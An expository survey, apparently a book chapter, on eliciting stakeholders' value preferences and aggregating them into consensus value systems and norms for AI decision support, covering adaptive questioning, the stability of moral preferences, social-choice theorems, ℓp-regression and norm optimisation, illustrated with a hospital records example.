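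Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the maximin version on 193 online workers. The workers compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, based on data from the United Kingdom. Each person answered one set of questions chosen adaptively by the algorithm and another chosen at random, in either order, then chose between the resulting policies. The adaptive questions did 21 per cent better than the random ones at finding policies that people preferred. This is good evidence that adaptive questions work outside simulations, though the participants were not the doctors or patients whom the policy would affect.

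### Starting from a guess about the answers

The minimax method ignores how likely each possible w is. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible w, called a prior, and update it after every answer. If all values of w are equally likely at first, C has an expected loss of 0.16 compared with choosing the best specification, even though its maximum regret is 0.4. A Bayesian designer might consider that loss small enough to adopt C without asking any questions.

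Many Bayesian methods select the question expected to reveal the most about w, but that question isn't always the most useful one for choosing a specification. In the example, the most informative question is "A or B?", because each answer is equally likely. It reveals which value the stakeholder puts first, but C could still be best either way, so the designer always needs a second question to be certain. Starting with "A or C?" reveals slightly less about w but settles the choice 40 per cent of the time, so the designer needs 1.6 questions on average.

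*VISTA* (2026) addresses this mismatch when choosing survey questions. It scores each question by how much the answer should help predict the person's answers to the questions that matter later, and stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the initial best score. The number of questions therefore varies from person to person.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to supply a prior over a user's preferences, then updates it with the user's choices. This was more accurate than starting with no information, but the advantage faded quickly. It disappeared after one observed choice on three of seven datasets, though 2 to 4 percentage points remained at the end on three others. Models trained on other people's choices remained more accurate than this method. A hospital with records of past decisions would therefore probably do better to use them than to rely on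 a language model to predict what physicians want.

Some designers might go further and let a language model answer all the questions on a stakeholder's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences obtained this way depend on how the question is asked and which model answers it. It recommends checking them against people's judgements. Because people are inconsistent too, it suggests asking people and models the same questions to see whether models are less consistent.

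### Games and interviews

Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) presented a game for eliciting people's ethical preferences, which they describe as more dynamic and engaging than questionnaires or simple dilemmas (*Serious games for ethical preference elicitation*, AAMAS). Engagement may keep people answering for longer, but it doesn't make their choices a better guide to what they want. Players may enjoy taking risks in a game that they would never accept in a hospital. A convincing test would compare people's choices in the game with their later decisions at work.

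*Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI*, a broader research roadmap by Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, lists games, questionnaires, observation and interviews by language models as ways to learn people's preferences. It warns that people may give the answer they think is right instead of their real preference, and that experience changes preferences. For example, a driver who cares mostly about speed may become more cautious after an accident.

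A language model can ask open-ended questions and follow up on the answers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced a general version of this called generative active task elicitation, in which a model questions the user and then predicts their decisions. This can uncover considerations the designer hadn't thought of, whereas minimax questions can only narrow down the weights of values already on the list. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) combines dialogue that encourages reflection with chosen examples, so that each person can work out their own definition of a value. A hospital could use such a system to discover that its legal department and administration define privacy differently before asking either to weigh it against safety.

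In Yun and colleagues' month-long study, a language model that learned from casual chats predicted people's survey answers only moderately well. A model that asked targeted questions might do better.

Interviews may also shift people's priorities temporarily, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* found for conversations with language models. In each of the three phases of this preregistered experiment, 200 adults read a dilemma, wrote advice and answered a values questionnaire. In the second phase, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. Because both groups saw AI-written text, the comparison isolates the effect of conversation but doesn't measure any effect of reading the text itself.

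### When people change their answers

People's answers to moral questions can vary even when nobody tries to influence them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

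On easy pairs, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial ones, they departed from it around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average across the two studies. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to a repeated question. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these rates of departure, since someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will, if asked twice, contradict themselves about 24 per cent of the time.

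Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were least stable when the two patients scored about equally under the respondent's estimated priorities. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern, which supports its use for single choices.

However, random slips around fixed priorities may not fully explain people's inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, only about 6 points more than models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers, since even models of an artificial participant who followed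 one rule without error agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. The remaining 9-point gap suggests that real people were less consistent than any fixed rule, but it doesn't show whether they changed their minds or were momentarily uncertain.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found average instability of 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the question. Models trained on an individual's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more questions separated them from the training data.

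Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an agent should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide. An agent can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, so this is another case of the identification problem. Asking for reasons can help, but it may also change a person's mind. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their view of whether a feature mattered while discussing it.

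These participants all made hypothetical decisions about kidneys, and most of those in the earlier study were in the United States. Doctors with experience of such decisions might be more consistent, and a legal department with a written policy probably would be. Still, the results are a problem for any method that asks each question once and treats the answer as permanent.

Adaptive methods are especially vulnerable to unreliable answers, because the most informative questions are often close calls, where answers are least stable. In the example with three specifications, suppose the stakeholder's true w is 0.9 but they mistakenly say they prefer C to A. If they then correctly say they prefer C to B, the software will report a maximum regret of 0 for C, although A is better by 0.3. Johnston and colleagues tested an existing algorithm that guards against this by allowing a limited amount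 of inconsistency across all the answers, so "C over A" would no longer completely rule out a w above 0.6. Bayesian methods can treat each answer as only probably correct. Both approaches handle occasional mistakes, but neither detects a change in a person's values unless the software asks again later.

Designers can also check whether a change would affect the decision. If a stakeholder's weight on safety moves between 0.4 and 0.6 from week to week, their ranking of safety and privacy will keep reversing, but C will remain the best specification. If the weight sometimes reaches 0.8, A will be better then, and the designer should find out why the weight rises before settling on a rule.

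## Combining many people's value systems

Even when every stakeholder's preferences are stable and correctly recorded, combining them may not produce a best option. Suppose the hospital is considering three new specifications. Under A, any physician can open any record and share its contents. Under B, physicians can disclose a record only with the patient's consent, except in an emergency. Under C, physicians and government officers must present a case before opening a record.

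| Party | Ranking | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | A, B, C | A never delays treatment, while C delays it even in an emergency |
| Legal department | B, C, A | B protects consent, and C at least requires a reason |
| Agency | C, A, B | C gives officers access, and under A a physician might pass information to them |

If the parties vote on two specifications at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever specification the hospital adopts, there is another that two of the three parties prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

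Voting in rounds hides the problem without solving it. If the parties choose between A and B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins. The specification that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He wanted a rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking and meets five conditions:

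- The rule works whatever rankings people have (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (weak Pareto).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

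Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains what different methods give up to avoid this result.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering, since cycles can occur |
| Borda points | Independence, since the points depend on where people place other options |
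| Majority vote on options that lie along a scale | Unrestricted domain, since people's preferences must fit the scale |
| One party decides | Non-dictatorship |
| Comparing median grades, or adding up utilities | The restriction to rankings, since people supply more information |

Restricting the domain can work well when the parties disagree about only one thing. Suppose they accept the emergency exception in B but disagree about how long a physician's access should last. The legal department wants 1 hour, the administration 24 and the agency 72, and each party likes a duration less the further it is from that party's favourite. The median favourite, 24 hours, beats every other duration in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds for any odd number of voters with such "single-peaked" preferences. The hospital's three specifications don't fit this pattern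 because they differ in several ways.

Grades also avoid Arrow's theorem, but only if people use them in the same way. If the legal department uses "acceptable" only for rules it would defend in court, and the agency uses it for any rule that wouldn't cause a disaster, their grades provide no more information than rankings would, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking helps less than one might expect. The rule could be allowed to treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while still ranking A above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the other conditions hold, some group must then determine the result whenever its members agree, and each member can block any preference that goes against their own. If that group includes all three hospital parties, the rule ranks one specification above another only when all three agree,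 so it would rate A, B and C as tied. Every party also has a veto in the negotiations that Aydoğan and colleagues designed. The tie shows why bargaining needs more than the parties' rankings to reach a result.

Analysts who infer people's value rankings from their arguments face a related difficulty. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies debates in which an objection fails if it appeals to a weak value and its target appeals to a much stronger one. Several rankings of the values can explain why a person accepts the same objections. The paper proves that, under standard conditions, no method of combining people's rankings can guarantee the same collective ranking whichever of these the analyst picks. An analyst's arbitrary choice could therefore affect what the group appears to value. As an alternative, the paper proposes a procedure that derives preferences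 directly from the objections each person accepts.

### Strategic misreporting

People can also change the result by misstating their preferences. Suppose the hospital's software collects rankings, compares A with B, and then compares the winner with C. If everyone ranks the options honestly, C wins, which is the administration's last choice. If the administration instead submits the ranking B, A, C, then B beats both A and C, and the administration gets its second choice. The agency can't undo this, because two of the three ballots now put B first.

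Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers every voting rule that accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless one person always determines the winner, there will be some situation in which a person can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for this strategic misreporting.

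Voters can easily manipulate the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences, and Borda reportedly replied to such criticism that he had designed his method for honest people. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter moves B to last place, A wins by 7 to 6. That voter ranked A above B both times, so the example also shows that the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

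Randomising the rule doesn't help much. If a randomised rule never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone considers worse than another, it amounts to choosing one party by lottery and adopting its favourite. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median works better. In the dispute over emergency access, the agency gains nothing by asking for 200 hours instead of 72, because the median is still 24.

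The theorem concerns votes on options, but people have the same incentive to misreport when software chooses a specification from their value weights. A party that understands the calculation can report whichever weights lead to the specification it wants. Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might also deliberately mislead agents that learn their preferences from feedback. They called for mechanisms that encourage truthful answers and for tests of how many dishonest participants each step of value inference can withstand.

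### Consensus by ℓp-regression

Combining value systems means combining people's rankings of values with their judgments of how well each action or policy serves each value. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a method for combining both. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extended the method and tested it on two surveys. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) described it as the only method yet proposed for aggregating value systems.

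The method looks for the numbers that are closest overall to everyone's own. If x_ij is person i's number for item j, c_j is the consensus for that item and w_i is the person's influence, the software chooses c to minimise

[Σ over people i and items j of w_i · |x_ij − c_j|^p]^(1/p)

It does this once for people's preferences among the values and once for their judgements of how the options serve those values. Everyone must use the same list of values and the same list of options.

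The parameter p sets how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, a gap of 0.6 between a person and the consensus counts six times as much as a gap of 0.1. At p = 2, it counts 36 times as much. As p grows, the largest gap dominates, and at p = ∞ only the largest gap counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 the utilitarian setting, because it minimises the total gap, and p = ∞ the egalitarian one.

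Suppose five people give privacy weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The last column shows what happens if the fifth person reports 1.0 instead of 0.9.

| Setting | Consensus | Total gap | Largest gap | Consensus if the fifth person reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| p = 3 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
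| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

At p = ∞, the fifth person can bring the consensus closer to what they want by exaggerating as much as possible. The two people at 0.2 could respond by reporting 0, which would move the midpoint to 0.5. If people at both ends always exaggerate fully, the consensus is 0.5 whatever anyone really thinks. Liscio and colleagues also noted that a single misreport can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. An honest mistake can do the same. If software misreads one unusual person's survey answers, the midpoint moves by half the size of the error, while the median doesn't change unless the error moves that person past it.

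Setting p = ∞ protects the person furthest from the consensus, so "egalitarian" here means helping the worst-off, whereas Murukannaiah and colleagues' egalitarian posture aims to reduce disparity. Lera-Leri and colleagues left out a separate principle of equity because including one often leaves the optimisation problem with no solution.

The method also treats each item separately, so the parts of the consensus may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose each hospital party gives a weight of 0.6 to its own top value and 0.2 to each of the others. The median weights for safety, privacy and security are then 0.2 each, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. At p = ∞, the weights are 0.4 each and add up to 1.2. Rescaling either set gives equal weights of one third, which none of the parties chose.

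### What the surveys showed

The European Values Study surveys people across Europe about their beliefs. Lera-Leri and colleagues used it to build a simple value system of two values, religiosity and permissiveness, for each of 34 countries. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives. The researchers then combined the countries' value systems in two ways, first giving every country equal influence and then weighting each by its population. In the table, religiosity ranks first when the number is above 0.5.

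| Setting | Preference for religiosity, equal influence | Preference for religiosity, influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| p = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| p = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined European ranking puts permissiveness first at p = 2 and religiosity first at p = 3. Populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain pull the result towards permissiveness at low values of p, but the weights stop mattering as p grows. The egalitarian figure of 0.58 is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

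The way influence was assigned also affected judgements about particular questions. At p = 1, with equal influence, the consensus among both religious and non-religious people was that same-sex couples are not as good at parenting as other couples. With influence based on population, the consensus was almost exactly neutral among religious people and positive among non-religious people.

These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about European values. The researchers labelled everyone who did not consider religion important as "permissive", although such people in Georgia disapproved of divorce and strongly disapproved of same-sex parenting. The method also uses how many people in a country hold a view as a measure of how strongly the country holds it.

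The second test used 795 value systems estimated from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness tied for first with nature and landscape, and the other three values tied behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness ranked first alone. At p = ∞, all five values tied at position 3, so a municipality that chose this setting to protect minorities would not learn which values to put first.

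For the 1s and 0s that record which values are relevant to which policies, the consensus was even less informative at the extremes of p. No value was relevant to a policy for more than half the participants, so at p = 1 the consensus was 0 everywhere. At p = ∞ it was 0.5 everywhere, because at least one person had given each answer. Only intermediate settings preserved any differences. At p = 2, for example, the consensus showed that 45 per cent of participants connected leadership with the policy of letting the municipality take charge.

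In a ranking with no content, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a person's ranking and the consensus from 3 positions to 2, and raised the average gap by only 8 per cent. Including the minority had a much larger effect on the average for the relevance judgements, where halving the largest gap made the average gap about seven times as large.

Arrow's theorem still applies when the method combines rankings. Averaging people's rank positions at p = 2 gives the same order as the Borda rule, so the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from fourth to fifth, although ordinal rankings don't measure the size of these steps.

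### Several agreements instead of one

People may fall into camps with no sensible midpoint. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let a population settle into several agreements. Each person's agent starts with that person's weights and scores, and a tolerance for each. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It links two agents if their current weights and scores are close enough, using the smaller of their tolerances as the limit.
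2. Each agent moves its numbers a little towards those of the agents it is linked to.
3. Each agent also moves a little back towards its own original numbers. This pull weakens over time.
4. If an agent's numbers are no longer valid, for example because its weights don't add up to 1, the software replaces them with the nearest valid ones.

Moving a weight away from its original value reduces an agent's utility most for the values the agent weighted most heavily. Lowering a weight from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces utility four times as much as lowering one from 0.2 to 0.1. Agents that remain connected eventually reach the same weights, which maximise the group's total utility. Agents share their weights only with those they are linked to, which could protect privacy better than storing everyone's data on one server. In the tests, however, every agent could contact every other agent in each round.

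The linking rule is meant to keep the group's agreement within every member's tolerance, but it doesn't guarantee this. The software compares agents' current positions with each other and never checks how far each has moved from where it began. Suppose five people divide their weight between privacy and safety, with privacy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and all have a tolerance of 0.3. The Euclidean distance between neighbours in this chain is 0.28, so they link, and if they move in small enough steps, all five settle at a privacy weight of 0.5. The people at the ends have then moved 0.57, almost twice their tolerance.

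The rule can also miss acceptable agreements. With a tolerance of 0.3, the administration and the legal department could both accept the midpoint between their weights. But they start 0.57 apart, so the software would not link them unless other agents with intermediate views drew them together.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey and on 36 countries in the European Values Study. They gave everyone the same tolerances, which they took from the distances between pairs of participants or countries. They did not ask the participants how far they would move.

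| Tolerance | Groups among 876 participants | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested, since a lower tolerance already gave one group |

With the tightest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many much smaller ones, often with only one person. The differences between groups were easier to interpret when there were eight. One group ranked becoming a major energy supplier first among the six policies, while another ranked it last.

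The two groups of countries were a mostly Western European one that leaned towards permissiveness and a mostly Eastern European one, with Italy and Portugal, that leaned towards religiosity. (The paper reports that the religious group judged divorce and same-sex parenting more favourably. Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures for individual countries point the other way, so the labels are probably swapped.)

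### Does splitting people up make them better off?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a "substantial improvement in individual utilities" over ℓp-regression. But they define utility as closeness to a person's own value system, so using smaller groups raises it almost by definition. For example, the five people have privacy weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and each person's loss can be measured as the squared distance from their group's consensus. With one group at the mean of 0.4, the total loss is 0.34. If the fifth person forms a separate group, the others settle at 0.275 and the total loss falls to 0.0275, a reduction of more than 90 per cent. If everyone forms their own group, the loss is zero, so the best result on this measure requires no agreement between people.

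The comparison also favoured the new method because the researchers tested it only against p = 1 and p = ∞. They left out p = 2, which minimises squared distances and is therefore closest to their own measure of utility. Comparing the method with ordinary clustering software, set to produce the same number of groups, would have been a more demanding test and would have shown whether the negotiation-like process adds anything beyond grouping similar people.

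Consensus weights close to people's own also don't reliably give them the decisions they want. The consent rule scores 10 for privacy and 2 each for safety and security, while case-by-case access scores 5 for privacy and 8 each for the others. If safety and security have equal weights, the consent rule is better whenever privacy's weight is above about 0.55. A legal department that gives privacy a weight of 0.6 would therefore lose its preferred rule whether the consensus weight was 0.5 or 0.1. By the paper's measure, however, it would be far better off with 0.5.

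*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) proposes a more useful standard, which is that decisions based on the consensus should stay as close as possible to those each person's own value system would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues cite this principle as the reason for their tolerances, but their tests don't measure whether the decisions match. A follow-up could check whether the group rankings are better than a single ranking at predicting how the Dutch participants divided their points.

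Several agreements are useful when different groups can live under different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if like-minded people live near each other. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing and electoral campaigns. People who answered a consultation on energy policy might object to this use, and Liscio and colleagues argue that value inference is legitimate only if stakeholders consent to it.

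When everyone must share one rulebook, the groups can at most be a starting point. Eight representatives could negotiate a rulebook, while 876 people could not. Generative social choice makes a similar reduction by using language models to draft statements that represent a population. But someone must then decide whether a group of one person has the same say as a group of several hundred. Counting all groups equally gives people with unusual values a great deal of power, while counting them by size may let the largest group dominate much as it would have without grouping.

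### Who chooses the ethical posture

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to a "decision-maker". This gives that person considerable power, since moving from p = 2 to p = 3 reversed the ranking in the European data. The value of p alone is also not enough to tell whether the consensus is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian extreme, because the point where it is about equally far from both varies between datasets. That point was near p = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. They therefore advise decision-makers to plot the results for different values of p before choosing one, although this also lets a decision-maker pick whichever p gives the answer they wanted.

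Letting the stakeholders vote on p doesn't remove this problem. Among the five people with different privacy weights, the three at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 would choose p = 1, because it gives the lowest consensus weight. The person at 0.4 would choose p = 2, and the one at 0.9 would choose p = ∞. The majority would therefore get the setting that favours it. If people voted before they knew the estimates, nobody could tell which setting would help them, and they would have to consider how it would feel to be the outlier.

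They could also vote on a principle whose meaning doesn't depend on the data. For example, the hospital could agree in advance to reduce the largest gap as far as possible without raising the average gap by more than 10 per cent. An analyst could then find the value of p that comes closest to doing this. The parties would have to agree on each person's influence too, because switching between equal influence and influence by population also reversed the European ranking at p = 1 and p = 2.

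The choice of method for combining values may rarely matter in practice. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares adding people's utilities with multiplying them (the Nash product). Multiplying penalises options that leave somebody with very little. In the first set of hospital scores, emergency sharing only has the highest total, 18 against 16 for access by case. Access by case has the higher product, 140 against 72, because the agency gives emergency sharing a score of only 1. But in the paper's data, the two methods disagreed in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one dataset about moral decisions, and in 89 of 12,600 in another.

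Those rates of 1.5 and 0.7 per cent are still a concern, because the methods disagree when one option gives a higher total but leaves someone much worse off, and that is when the posture matters most to that person. The paper also points out that a small percentage can mean a very large number of decisions once software makes them automatically.

Liscio and colleagues instead suggest computing results under several principles at once, because people may not agree on one. If every principle leads to the same rule, the parties can adopt it without agreeing on a principle; otherwise, they at least know what they disagree about. Liscio and colleagues also want stakeholders to have a way to challenge the outcome, where they could ask for a more egalitarian setting.

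### The same ranking with different meanings

People who rank values in the same order may still want different things. In the European data, Denmark and Estonia look almost identical if one considers only the ranking, with preferences for religiosity of 0.24 and 0.26. Both put permissiveness first by a wide margin. Their judgements of same-sex parenting are opposed, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Country | Preference for religiosity | Judgement by religious people | Judgement by non-religious people |
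|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Estonia | 0.26 | −0.52 | −0.23 |

A method that combined only rankings would treat the two countries as in near-perfect agreement. Both ℓp-regression and the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by combining people's judgements as well as their preferences. However, they combine judgements and preferences separately, which can produce a result that nobody wants.

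Suppose the legal department and the administration are comparing two specifications, D and E. The legal department gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, while the administration does the reverse. They also disagree about how well each specification serves each value.

| | D: privacy | D: safety | E: privacy | E: safety | Total for D | Total for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
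| Administration | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Consensus (average of both) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Both parties prefer D, but the consensus value system ranks E above D, 7 to 3. Averaging gives each party's opinion about a value the same influence, however little the party cares about it. The administration's high score for E on privacy outweighs the judgement of the department that cares most about privacy, even though privacy barely affects the administration's own decision. At the level of specifications, the method therefore violates weak Pareto, a condition few people would willingly give up.

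Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, found that weak Pareto can also fail when an agent combines the verdicts of different moral theories. Their agent takes context into account, including that theories that judge actions by their consequences assume those consequences can be predicted. They argue that the failure is a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. That defence doesn't apply to D and E, who share the same context, because the reversal comes only from averaging weights and scores separately.

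Designers can avoid this reversal by calculating each party's total for each specification before combining the totals. D then wins by 10.8 to 9.2. This method requires the parties' totals to be on comparable scales, and it leaves the hospital with a chosen specification but no shared account of what privacy means or how much it matters.

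## Computing a set of norms from value preferences

Once the hospital has ranked or weighted its values, a designer can calculate which norms serve those values best, without bargaining. Some methods choose the best combination from a list of candidate norms. Others start with norms that contain adjustable numbers, such as how many hours a physician's emergency access lasts, and search for the best settings.

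### Scoring candidate norms

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, had the designer state directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive these numbers from judgements about actions. For each value, the designer gives an action two scores between −1 and 1. The first, α⁺, measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the second, α⁻, how praiseworthy it is not to. The two can't both be positive or both negative. A norm's effect on the value is then

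obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

permission: k(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The designer chooses a value of k between 0 and 1 to set how much a permission counts compared with an obligation. These norms do not include a second party, so a permission here is weaker than an authorization.

Suppose the hospital has two values, safety and privacy, and three candidate norms. The first permits physicians to share a record with each other in an emergency without the patient's consent. The second prohibits such sharing, and the third obliges physicians to log a reason whenever they open a record. For safety, the designer scores sharing 1 and not sharing −0.8, because a missing record can delay treatment. For privacy, the scores are −0.8 and 0.4, respectively. If k is 1, permitting sharing promotes safety by 0.9 and demotes privacy by 0.6.

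The method also turns the value ranking into weights. The lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets 1 more than the sum of the weights below it, so two values get 2 and 1, and three get 4, 2 and 1. A norm's score is the weighted sum of its effects.

| Norm | Effect on safety | Effect on privacy | Score if safety ranks first | Score if privacy ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
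| Permit emergency sharing | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Prohibit emergency sharing | −0.9 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Oblige logging | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With safety first, the software solves this problem, where each x is 1 if the hospital adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't:

maximise 1.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.3x₃, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1

The constraint stops the hospital from both permitting and prohibiting the same thing. A similar constraint excludes redundant pairs, such as a duty to log every opening and a duty to log openings at night. Here the solution is to permit sharing and require logging. If privacy came first, the solution would be to prohibit sharing and require logging. Designers can easily check three norms by hand, but 40 candidate norms have about a trillion combinations, so they use standard optimisation software.

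The parties don't need to argue about logging, because it is the better choice under either ranking. Their disagreement does matter for emergency sharing, which is the better choice only while privacy counts less than 1.5 times as much as safety. The method turns every two-value ranking into a ratio of two to one, so it would prohibit emergency sharing for a legal department that puts privacy first but weights it only 1.4 times as heavily as safety, even though that department should accept it.

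The action scores matter as much as the weights. If the designer had scored sharing at −0.4 for privacy instead of −0.8, permitting it would win even with privacy ranked first. When an action is worthwhile overall, the formulas also score obliging it higher than permitting it, unless k is 1, in which case the two tie. Physicians' discretion affects the scores only if someone lists it as a value.

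### A test on European survey data

Serramia and colleagues applied the 2023 method to the European Values Study, using the values of religiosity and permissiveness. They asked which norms Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should have on adoption by same-sex couples and on justified divorce.

| Country | People who consider religion important | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
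|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the choice of norms is sensitive to a society's value system.

In this test, however, the weighted sum is the whole population's average survey answer, which a government could calculate without using values. The weight of religiosity is the percentage in the table, and its score for an action is those people's average answer to a survey question about that action. The weight and score of permissiveness are calculated in the same way from everyone else. A better test would predict people's views on a rule from their values and then ask them about that rule.

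### When many minor norms outweigh an important one

Adding up scores can also override the value ranking. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) gives the example of an airport that ranks free movement above safety. One candidate norm lets everyone cross the border freely. Six others require checks, such as showing a passport or passing through security. Under the 2018 method, free crossing scores 2 and each check scores 1, so a set of three compatible checks beats free crossing by 3 to 2. *Value-aligned AI*, by the same three researchers, describes this as a risk of selecting "mediocre" norms and warns that the numerical scores are hard to set and can bias the result.

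Their 2020 alternative needs no scores. The designer states only which values each norm promotes. The software ranks the norms by the values they promote, then compares sets of norms by how many top-ranked norms they contain, looking at lower ranks only to break ties. It does this by giving each norm a weight greater than the combined weight of all lower-ranked norms. In the airport example, free crossing gets 7 and each of the six checks gets 1, so the software chooses free crossing.

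In the hospital, this method gives the same answers as the scores. But the airport gives up every security check for a value it may rank only slightly higher. The 2020 version also ignores demotion, so it can't account for the time logging takes. The number of norms still matters when values tie. If the airport values safety and free movement equally, the method picks the three checks because there are more of them, so a designer can influence the result by listing more checks.

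### Tuning norms in a simulated society

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that Serramia and colleagues assume the link between norms and values without justifying it. They argue that researchers should measure how far a norm supports a value by the norm's outcomes. Sierra and colleagues (2021) set out the underlying view that a value's worth lies in the outcomes of actions aligned with it.

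In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) tested this approach on a simulated society of 200 agents, divided by wealth into five groups of equal size. At each step, the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then shared out among them. Ten agents always try to evade tax. Four norms, with twelve adjustable numbers in total, set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50 per cent) and the extra fine for evasion.

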